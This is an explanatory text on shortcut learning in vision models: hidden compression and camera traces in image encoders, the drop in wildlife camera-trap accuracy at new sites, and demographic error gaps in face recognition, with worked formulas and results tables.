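Testing for camera traces is harder, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their recorded camera data and covered the central 95 per cent of each image, so that too little remained for an encoder to recognise the subject. They also ensured that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. With every encoder trained on captions, such as CLIP, a classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

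An encoder could hold this information without it affecting its answers. To measure the effect, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image using the labels of the training images with the most similar representations. In one condition, the training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all the others had different compression. In the other, the images of the wrong classes had the same compression as the test image. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both. For some encoders, the accuracies differed considerably. The difference was largest for encoders trained on captions and smallest for self-supervised ones such as DINOv2, which learn from images without labels.

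They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern phone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture of a pair, an encoder had to find the other in a collection. Some encoders were almost perfect when the rest of the collection was taken with a different type of camera from the query picture. When the rest was taken with the same type, at least one of these encoders found the right picture less than 85 per cent of the time. In its errors, it ranked a picture of a different object from the same type of camera above a picture of the same object from the other type.

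### Measuring the link between compression and label

These tests do not explain why encoders keep the traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose that the traces help predict the labels during training, because pictures of the same subject often come from similar cameras and websites. To measure the link they use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for two unrelated categorical variables to 1 for a perfect association:

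$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{\text{cells}}\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Each cell is one combination of a class and a compression setting, and n is the number of images. A cell's expected count is the number of images it would contain if class and setting were unrelated, and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller.

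For example, a dataset might have 100 gull images and 100 sparrow images, each saved at high or low quality. If 60 of the gull images and 40 of the sparrow images are high quality, each of the four counts differs by 10 from its expected value of 50. Then χ² is 4 × 100/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. If all the gull images were high quality and all the sparrow images low, V would be 1.

Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 between JPEG settings and labels in ImageNet-1k, the standard subset, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, the full collection. Both links are weak. In the gull and sparrow example, a V of 0.047 would mean about 52 high-quality gulls and 48 high-quality sparrows. Part of each value is due to chance, because small random differences add up across many categories. If settings and labels were unrelated, V would still be about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, with its 1,000 categories and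 1.28 million images, and about 0.040 for ImageNet-21k. Correcting for chance gives roughly 0.04 and 0.05, so the link is still stronger in the full collection, but the gap is smaller.

Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to the traces than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet-1k. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because ImageNet-21k also has about ten times as many images and many more categories. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Stojnić and colleagues set the strength of the link themselves.

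### Tying compression to the class

They defined 22 JPEG settings, combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They then saved each training image using its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. V is roughly equal to p, so it is about 0.8 at p = 80 per cent. Since 1,000 classes share 22 settings, even at p = 100 per cent the setting only narrows the choice to about 45 classes, and the network still has to use the picture to choose among them.

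Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version, with these results:

- At p = 0, a classifier could barely identify the JPEG setting from the network's output. It did better with a network trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that the natural link, though weak, has some effect.
- As p rose, the output revealed more about the compression, and compression interfered more with recognition.
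- Accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall noticeably while the link was weak, but it fell increasingly as the link became stronger.
- Accuracy rose with p when the test images had the same link between class and compression as the training images. A held-out test would therefore have made the network with the strongest shortcut look like the best one.

As the link with JPEG became stronger, the network's output also revealed more about resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The network had apparently learned to rely on fine pixel detail in general. Early layers pick up these traces in every network. Deeper layers partly discard them in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but keep them in one trained with a strong link.

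In another version, some classes had a fixed setting for all their images and the rest had random settings. This seemed to increase sensitivity more than partially linking every class to a setting. One likely reason is that the fully linked classes contain no exceptions, which in Waterbirds reduce a network's reliance on the background.

### Camera settings in captioned photographs

Captioned collections have no fixed classes, so Stojnić and colleagues grouped captions into 6,238 topics. They used about 40 million images that still had their camera data, taken from Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned version of the LAION collection. Some topics are linked to camera settings in ways a photographer would expect. For example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, because the photographer stands far from the players.

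They drew three samples of 6.4 million images each. In the random sample, V between topic and camera settings (manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed) was 0.255. They strengthened the link to 0.396 in the second sample by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, and weakened it to 0.166 in the third by evening out the topics within each combination. These values are for different variables than the ImageNet ones, so they do not show that the link is stronger in captioned collections.

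Networks trained with CLIP's method were consistently most distracted by traces when trained on the sample with the strongest link, and tended to be least distracted when trained on the sample with the weakest. They also recognized ordinary ImageNet images best after training on the weakest link and worst after training on the strongest. How well a classifier could read the camera data from the networks' output showed no clear pattern. The distraction results support the hypothesis, but the difference in ImageNet accuracy could have another cause, because the sampling also changed how often each topic appeared.

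### Augmentation and adversarial removal

One remedy is augmentation, which randomly alters the images during training. If a network is trained on some images that are blurred, some in altered colours and some in grey, all with their original labels, it can't depend on fine detail that the alterations destroy. Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to camera and compression traces because their training uses heavy augmentation. To test this, they trained a CLIP model with and without augmentation. Augmentation greatly reduced the processing traces in the model's output and reduced the camera traces less consistently. It can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another model trained on captions, also encodes relatively little about compression without heavy augmentation.

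Stojnić and colleagues found that, in ImageNet training, blur alone reduced the effect of processing traces but did little about camera traces. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both.

The other remedy works on an encoder that is already trained. Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer f, which transforms the encoder's output x, and a classifier h, which tries to identify the JPEG setting from f(x). Training alternates between the two. First h learns to identify the setting, and then f changes to make this harder, by minimising

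$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)^{\top}x_i}{\tau}\right)-\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ m_i=m_j}}\ln\!\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)^{\top}f(x_j)}{\tau}\right)\right]+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\,\Big\|\,h(f(x_i))\right)$$

The α term keeps the new output close to the original, so that f doesn't erase the content along with the traces. The β term pushes apart images with the same JPEG setting m. The γ term pushes h towards giving all M settings equal probability. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, τ controls how sharply it does so, and N is the number of images.

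The table compares the remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The last three columns give the accuracy difference, in percentage points, between conditions where traces help and conditions where they mislead.

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified (chance 17%) | Ordinary accuracy | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
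| Augmentation | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Adversarial removal used only JPEG labels, yet it also reduced the gaps for resizing and camera type. This helps developers, who can easily recompress their images but can't retake them with other cameras. The result also contrasts with an earlier study of visible shortcuts, in which removing one shortcut strengthened others.

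Neither remedy removes the traces completely, since a classifier can still identify the JPEG setting well above chance. Each also lowered this ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by about one point. Stojnić and colleagues say that their remedies do not sacrifice performance. That claim better fits the widely used encoders they treated with adversarial removal, whose accuracy held steady or rose slightly.

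### Harm in ordinary use

Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much these traces affect practical tasks and the benchmarks used to compare encoders. They made their compression tests deliberately extreme by choosing the training images' settings according to the correct answer for each test image. When Ramos and colleagues gave the training images random settings instead, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with identical settings throughout. In the controlled experiments, weak links did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and the link in ImageNet is even weaker.

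The search across two types of camera is closer to ordinary use. Someone might photograph a building with a phone and search for it in an archive that has old camera pictures of that building and recent phone pictures of other buildings. But the test does not measure how often real archives are divided this way.

Stojnić and colleagues also report that the remedies improve recognition of unusual images. With augmentation, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent on sketches and from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent on paintings and other artistic versions of objects. These gains may not show that the traces had been doing harm, because training on grey and blurred pictures may itself prepare a network for sketches. Adversarial removal gives better evidence because it uses only recompressed photographs. It improved recognition of unusual images in many of the encoders most sensitive to the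 traces, but sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

Traces can also help detect generated images, although differences in compression between real and generated examples can mislead the detectors. To measure the harm directly, researchers could study a system already in use, such as a shop's image search. When the website changes its compression settings, they could save the same pictures with the old and new settings and compare the system's errors on each set. Any difference would come from the compression, because the pictures would show the same things.

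## Wildlife cameras: many images from few places

In pictures from wildlife cameras, the possible shortcut is the background, which fills most of the frame. Ecologists fix these cameras, called camera traps, to trees or posts, where an animal's heat or movement triggers them. Nobody composes the picture, so the animals are often off-centre, half hidden or badly lit, unlike most of those in ImageNet. But the camera may stay in place for months, and every picture from it shows the same fallen log and gap in the trees.

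A wildlife camera often takes a burst of several frames, about a second apart, each time it is triggered. Wind and warm air also trigger it, so many frames are empty. Each place has its own mix of animals. If nine out of ten animals that pass a certain log are deer, the log is a spurious feature that predicts "deer", and the camera is a confounder.

A formula that statisticians use for clustered samples shows roughly how little more pictures from the same camera add. For k cameras with m pictures each, the sample is worth only as much as

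$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. Here ρ measures how alike two pictures from the same camera are, from 0 (no more alike than pictures from different cameras) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.1:

| Cameras | Pictures from each | Total | Worth in independent pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |

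Taking ten times as many pictures with the same ten cameras adds almost no information, while spreading the original 10,000 pictures over a hundred cameras makes them about nine times as informative. The formula is for estimating averages, such as the share of pictures with a deer, so it is only a guide for training a network.

### Recognition in Terra Incognita

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much accuracy a network loses at a new camera. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and labelled each with one of 15 classes, such as "coyote", "bobcat" or "bird", or as empty. All the cameras were in one region, so the task was to recognise familiar animals against unfamiliar backgrounds.

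They set aside nine cameras for testing and one for validation. From the other ten, they put pictures taken on odd days into a second test set and nearly all of those taken on even days into the training set. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have put different seasons in the two sets. This left 13,553 training images, which they used to fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet.

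| Error on test pictures | Cameras in the training set | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, empty frames included | 20.8% | 41.1% |
| Whole picture, animals only | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error roughly doubled at new cameras in every version of the test. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But a new camera also brings a new angle, distance and kind of flash, and this experiment can't separate their effects from that of the background, as Waterbirds can with its pasted backgrounds. Some mistakes had little to do with the background. Even with cropped pictures, the network classified one bobcat as a cat in all three frames of a burst, and another, in an unfamiliar pose, as a raccoon.

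### Splitting by image and by camera

Suppose ten cameras photograph only deer and foxes. Deer make up 90 per cent of the animals at five of them, and foxes make up 90 per cent at the other five. The background at a new place doesn't show which animal is more common there. Network A recognises the animal itself in 60 per cent of pictures. In the rest, it recognises the place and names the more common animal there, or guesses if the place is new. Network B ignores the background, recognises the animal in 75 per cent of pictures and guesses in the rest.

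| | Random split by image | Split by camera |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% |
| Network B | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% |

If the pictures are split at random, A's shortcut also works in the test, so a developer would choose A even though B is better at any new camera. Splitting by camera, so that all of a camera's pictures go into either training or the test, would lead the developer to choose B.

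Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, tested both splits on 47,279 images from 36 places in Alberta. Their best network classified 95.6 per cent of test images correctly with a random split, and 68.7 per cent when they held out a fifth of the places at a time. The cameras took images in bursts of five, and the random split put a tenth of all images in the test set. The chance that the other four images from a test image's burst were all in the test set too is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so nearly every test image had a near-copy in the training set.

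Backgrounds account for only part of the 27-point drop. Some species appeared at only a few places, so a network sometimes had to identify a species that was missing from its training set. Schneider and colleagues suggest about 1,000 training pictures per species as a rough target for reliable recognition, but they measured this with the random split, so it doesn't show how many are needed for a new camera.

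Keeping bursts together when splitting the data is not enough either. For *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), Paul Fergus grouped British wildlife pictures by burst and visual similarity before splitting them, but 16 to 18 per cent of the held-out pictures still shared a camera's view with a training picture. His network's F1, a score that penalises both missed animals and false identifications, averaged 0.991 across species on the held-out pictures. On pictures from MammalWeb, a separate British citizen-science archive, it averaged 0.850, or about 0.92 without one species that had only three pictures and scored zero. The MammalWeb score also includes mistakes in finding the animals, which the first test left out.

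Fergus compared the files and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 MammalWeb test pictures were exact copies of pictures in his own archive, so the "external" test set included some of the training set. He removed every burst that contained a copy, which left 20,212 pictures. He also reported results for 1,850 pictures from contributors with no copied pictures.

Camera-trap researchers adopted the split by camera fairly early. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), which accompanied a yearly competition, noted that most earlier systems had been trained and tested at the same places. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, included an iWildCam task. According to *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023), the task has 182 classes and 323 cameras and lets researchers compare accuracy at the training cameras with accuracy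 at others. Researchers still use it, but newer and larger tests give a better picture of current models. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night pictures from Japan, still calls the loss of accuracy at new places a central challenge.

### Adding places

Beery and colleagues also trained on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from their training cameras. With images cropped to the animals, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6, 83.0 and 83.4 per cent, so going from half to all of the pictures added 0.4 points. Fergus found no gain on MammalWeb from using ten times as many training examples. He drew the smaller sets at random from the whole archive, so they probably still covered most of its places.

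The evidence that more places help is less direct. In the experiment by Beery and colleagues, accuracy at new cameras hardly changed as the number of training cameras rose from two to ten. They expected the gap to narrow only with far more than ten. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, found that accuracy elsewhere rose as they pooled more projects, from one to 18. But extra projects add pictures, species and ways of mounting a camera as well as places. Isolating the effect of places would require training on the same number of pictures from 10, 50 and 250 cameras in one region.

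### Empty frames

An empty frame from each camera serves as a hard negative, like the empty lake labelled "duck: absent". It should help the network tell whether an animal is present, but it won't necessarily help identify the animal. After detecting an animal, the network can still use a familiar log to decide that it is a deer. This is consistent with the table above, where the error at new cameras was about 41 per cent with or without empty frames. The comparison is rough because Beery and colleagues removed the empty frames from the test set as well as the training set.

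Models do recognise empty pictures well in new places. Tabak and colleagues used American pictures to train a separate network for this task, and it was right on 91 to 94 per cent of pictures from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand.

Empty frames can also do harm if they are mislabelled. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) points out that a whole burst often gets one species label even if the animal appears in only one or two frames. An empty frame labelled "deer" teaches the network to associate the background with deer, a shortcut that correctly labelled empty frames would discourage.

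### Finding the animal first

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general detector, now called MegaDetector, to find animals of any species, and a local classifier, trained on a smaller set of labelled pictures, to name them. Finding an animal depends less on the place than naming it does. In the 2018 experiment, a detector's mean average precision fell only from about 77 per cent at training cameras to 71 per cent at new ones.

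Cropping to the animal halved the error at new cameras, from 41.0 to 19.6 per cent. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) used the same cameras and reports that accuracy dropped by about 15 per cent at new places with cropping and about 30 per cent without. But cropping also more than halved the error at the training cameras, because the animal fills more of the input. The error at new cameras was still 2.4 times the error at the training cameras, compared with 2.2 times for whole pictures. Cropping is therefore well worth doing, but it doesn't remove the effect of place, because a box around a deer still contains some grass, and the light and angle are still those of that camera.

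The detector's mistakes also carry through to the classifier. Fergus used MegaDetector followed by a classifier with no "empty" class, and this system reported an animal in 848 of 2,857 empty frames. A better classifier left the number at 848, because it also had to assign a species to every false detection. Training the classifier on empty frames, or on the false detections in them, could help.

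### Pooled projects

Google's SpeciesNet takes pooling furthest, with a training set that Fergus puts at more than 65 million images. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes how SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a classifier that has more than 2,000 labels, removes species not expected in the country, and gives a genus, family or broader group when confidence in a species is low.

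Fergus compared it with DeepFaune, a European classifier built from pictures from more than 50 French partners, and with two versions of DeepFaune that he had fine-tuned on British animals. DeepFaune has no separate labels for some British species, such as red and grey squirrels, so he also scored every model at DeepFaune's level of detail.

| Accuracy on MammalWeb | Exact species | DeepFaune's level of detail | Same, contributors with no copied pictures |
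|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

SpeciesNet's result looks worse than it is. About three quarters of its failures in the middle column are the 4,157 pictures it labelled only "deer family", "animal", "bird" or "mammal". Many of those labels were presumably correct but too vague to count. They are still of little use to a survey that has to tell roe deer from muntjac, and a worldwide pool was not a substitute for a regional one here.

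The number of places limits the test as well as the training. DeepFaune's lead of 2.6 points over DeepFaune-UK 1.2 has a 95 per cent interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points if bursts are the unit of sampling, but −0.2 to 4.6 points if contributors are. We can't tell from twenty thousand pictures from a few dozen contributors which of these two models would do better at new sites.

Accuracy also varies widely between cameras, which an average doesn't show. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model for living things, at 546 cameras. The model received cropped images of the animals and a list of the species to expect. Its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent at 161 cameras but was only 50 to 80 per cent at 162 others.

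Training a model on a camera's own earlier pictures can make it less accurate on later ones. At 20 cameras for which Jeon and colleagues give details, simple fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on later pictures from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent. Few animals pass in any one month, and most of them belong to one or two species. The animals and vegetation also change with the season, so even one camera's training pictures need variety over the year. Adjusting fewer parameters and giving rare species more weight raised average accuracy to 82.2 per cent.

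### The "transferability crisis"

In March 2026 PLOS Biology published *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article with no new experiments, by Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray of the University of Exeter. They argue that a benchmark score predicts a model's errors in use only if the test pictures vary in the same ways as the pictures it will be used on. Distance, angle, background and other species combine in so many ways that no test set can cover them all. They conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks.

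The camera-trap evidence comes from Tabak and colleagues, whose species model scored about 97 per cent on its own test and 36, 51, 56 and 91 per cent in four tests elsewhere. The 97 per cent came from a random split by image. Splitting by project would have corrected that figure before anyone tried the model elsewhere, so the example is stronger evidence against random splits by image than against benchmarks in general. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes an earlier test in Gabon, in which the model was right on 90 per cent of the pictures from 227 held-out camera stations.

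O'Shea-Wheller and Murray add that scores can be unrelated to true error rates, or even run opposite to them. They cite a study of bird flocks in which the top-scoring models were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. The result was milder for the Alberta pictures, where all six networks lost at least 26 points at new places but kept the same order except for the bottom two. This is weak evidence, because the differences between networks were small compared with the variation from one set of places to another, but it fits what Recht and colleagues found on ImageNetV2. A flawed test may overstate how well every model works and still rank similar models usefully.

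The article seems to have drawn no published reply so far. Its proposals are modest and easier to accept than its diagnosis. It proposes that researchers publish their test images, state the conditions under which a score should hold, and link to tools that let users try a model on their own labelled pictures. In the University of Exeter's announcement, Murray warns that a failing model can seem "very confident in its conclusions", which makes such trials more important. Users also need to include pictures from enough places. Labelling 250 pictures from each of two cameras mainly shows how the model performs at those two. Labelling 50 from each of ten takes the same work and gives a better idea of how it will perform at a new camera.

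## Face recognition: covering the people the system will meet

A wildlife classifier has to work at new places, and a face recognition system has to work on new people. Hardly anyone who unlocks a phone or crosses a border appears in the training set. The system can only work well for them if that set covers people like them, and "face recognition" can mean any of three tasks:

- Matching compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner.
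- Searching compares one photograph with a gallery of many people, as when police look for a suspect.
- Classifying sorts a face by sex, age or expression, without identifying anyone.

Matching and searching can use the same network, but classifying needs a different one, trained on labels such as "woman". Classification errors therefore don't measure how well a system identifies people.

### Training a network to match faces

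Developers usually begin by training an ordinary classifier in which each person in the training set is a category. They then discard the last layer, which can only identify those people, and keep the encoder. To compare two new photographs, the system uses the encoder to turn each into a vector and measures the angle between the vectors, which is smaller when the faces are more similar.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, compared four networks of this kind. The most accurate was usually ArcFace, which adds a margin to the cross-entropy loss. Each person j in the training set has a direction, and θ_j is the angle between that direction and the photograph's representation. If y is the right person, the loss is

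$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own person and 60 degrees from the nearest other person. With no margin and the common setting s = 64, the loss is almost zero, so the network learns almost nothing more from the photograph. A margin m of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, makes the 40 degrees count as 69. This raises the loss to about 8.7, so training keeps pulling the photograph towards its own person. The result is wide gaps between people, which also help the encoder separate people who weren't in the training set.

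Including many people gives the network many differences between faces to learn. Varied photographs of each person show it what to ignore, such as age, glasses and lighting. If all of someone's photographs come from one event, the network can learn to recognise the room or the jacket instead of the face. Similarly, people in Yale Faces B could be identified from corners of the images that contained no face.

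Gwilliam and colleagues compared adding photographs of people already in a set with adding new people. They started with 2,500 people in each of four groups and ten photographs per person, then added 12,500 photographs to one group. In all but one comparison, adding five photographs of each existing person raised accuracy much more than adding 1,250 new people. Extra pictures from the same wildlife camera added little, but in face recognition each person is a category, and ten pictures per category is few. Fifteen photographs of a person make 105 same-face pairs, compared with 45 for ten. The result may not hold for sets that already have a hundred photographs of each person.

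### Face photographs from the web

Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007, has 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. Only 1,680 of the people appear more than once, so it is a poor training set, and researchers mainly used it to test systems on 6,000 pairs of photographs. In 2014 Han and Jain estimated that about 78 per cent of the people in it were men and 84 per cent were white. High accuracy on it was therefore weak evidence that a system would work well on women or on people who were not white.

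Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M (2016) was large enough for training, with about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. Microsoft took the names from a public database and the photographs from web searches, without asking the people for consent. The "celebrities" included journalists and activists. Microsoft withdrew the set in 2019 after press reports, but could not recall existing copies. Racial Faces in the Wild, a test set that researchers still use, takes its pictures from MS-Celeb-1M.

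WebFace260M (2021) used the same method with 4 million names and 260 million faces. Search results for a name often show someone else, so WebFace260M used a network to remove wrong faces, retrained the network on the cleaned set and repeated both steps. This left 42 million photographs of 2 million people, an average of 21 per person. If the cleaning network confuses people in some group more often, it could also leave more wrong labels in that group, and adding more names would not fix this.

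### Classifying sex: Gender Shades and mascara

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of unequal errors on faces, tested programs that classify sex rather than programs that match faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and ran three commercial programs on them. The programs were right on 88 to 94 per cent of all the faces, but they misclassified 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Portraits from different countries might differ in quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, and the gap remained.

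A classifier of sex can also rely on a shortcut. Several teams had reported predicting a person's sex from iris texture, in one case with 97 per cent accuracy. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) visually inspected a public set of near-infrared eye images from 750 men and 750 women. Just over 60 per cent of the women's images showed mascara or eyeliner, and none of the men's did. Labelling every image with make-up "woman" and every other image "man" would therefore be right for about 60 per cent of the women and all of the men, or about 80 per cent overall, without using the iris.

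Mascara darkens the lashes, and programs that isolate the iris often leave some lashes in. Kuehlkamp and colleagues trained networks to tell men from women, using images of men and women with make-up. The networks reached 88 per cent accuracy on whole-eye images but 64 per cent on the iris region alone. Another network, given only the outline of the area masked as lashes and eyelids, did about as well as networks given the iris.

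Most of the earlier tests also put images of the same person in both the training and test sets, so a network could recognise the person instead of determining their sex. Accuracy averaged 77 per cent on a version of the data with this overlap and 61 per cent on a version without it, though the comparison is not exact because the two versions contain different images. The best method Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried reached 66 per cent without the overlap, and make-up may explain some of that accuracy. They recommend recording make-up for every image and collecting new image sets without it.

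### False matches and false non-matches

A matching system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second.

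Most systems use one threshold for everyone, so a group with slightly higher similarity scores can have far more false matches. Suppose one group's scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, with the threshold four standard deviations above the mean. The false match rate is then about 3 in 100,000. If another group's scores are one standard deviation higher, its false match rate at the same threshold is 135 in 100,000, about 43 times as high.

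The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures these rates for algorithms that developers submit. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 of these algorithms on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On good-quality portraits, they were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

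False non-match rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of 3, and which groups had higher rates depended on the photographs. In US police portraits, taken with standardised equipment, Black people had the lowest rate. In pictures taken hurriedly at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Photography can cause such gaps, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points up at a tall person.

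The gaps in false match rates also appear in good portraits, so poor photographs do not explain them. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. If their developers trained on more East Asian faces, this suggests that training data matters. But Grother and colleagues only tested finished algorithms, so they could not isolate the cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says only that under-representation in training data can produce the gaps, while NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) attributes them to both a lack of diverse training data and a failure to train for equal rates.

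### Gaps in gallery searches

A small false match rate becomes a large one in a gallery. If a search compares a photograph with N people independently, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N \approx N\times\text{FMR}$$

where FMR is the false match rate. In an example from NIST, a gallery has 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. A woman who is not in the gallery has an 18 per cent chance of a false match, and a man has a 0.8 per cent chance, although the gallery has four times as many men.

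The newest results, updated in December 2025, still show large gaps between groups. One matching algorithm falsely matched 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. By the formula above, a woman from the first group would have about a 75 per cent chance of a false match when compared with a gallery of 100 other women from that group.

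NIST also tested searches directly, with a gallery of about 350,000 people. With one algorithm, East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced false matches about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so the algorithm itself accounts for a factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Some search algorithms had no detectable gap even in 2019, including one that was by many measures the most accurate. So large gaps are avoidable, at least for some searches, but the tests do not show how much of the difference between algorithms came from training data.

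NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which causes more false non-matches for everyone. This does not help in police searches that have no threshold and always return, say, the 50 most similar people. If the suspect is not in the database, all 50 are wrong and a human reviewer must reject every one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face misidentification, as of March 2026.

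### Balanced training sets

The obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of people from each group. BUPT-Balancedface does this with 7,000 people in each of four groups, which it calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Gwilliam and colleagues drew 89 training sets from it, all with 5,000 people and 18 photographs of each, and varied only the mix. They tested the networks on pairs from Racial Faces in the Wild and measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies. These are some of the results for ArcFace, in per cent except for the variance:

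| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, the rest equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| African only | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
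| Caucasian only | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |

Training on the balanced set still left a gap of 9 points between Caucasian faces and the two groups with the worst results. This contradicts the claim in some earlier papers that equal shares are best. It does not contradict the case for wider coverage, because the balanced set still did much better than Caucasian faces alone. Gwilliam and colleagues also cite Albiero and colleagues (2020), who found that a gap between men and women persisted after balancing.

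The paper favours sets with more African faces because of their lower variance in accuracy between groups, which is a doubtful measure. The mix with the lowest variance was less accurate than the balanced set for every group, and its accuracies were more equal mostly because it did worse on Caucasian and Indian faces. A set of half African and half Caucasian faces had higher variance than the balanced set but was more accurate for every group, including the two it left out, and had the best worst-group accuracy in the table. The variances are also noisy. Two mixes with 27 and 28 per cent African faces had variances of 10.4 and 12.2, so the 8.2 at 30 per cent may be partly luck.

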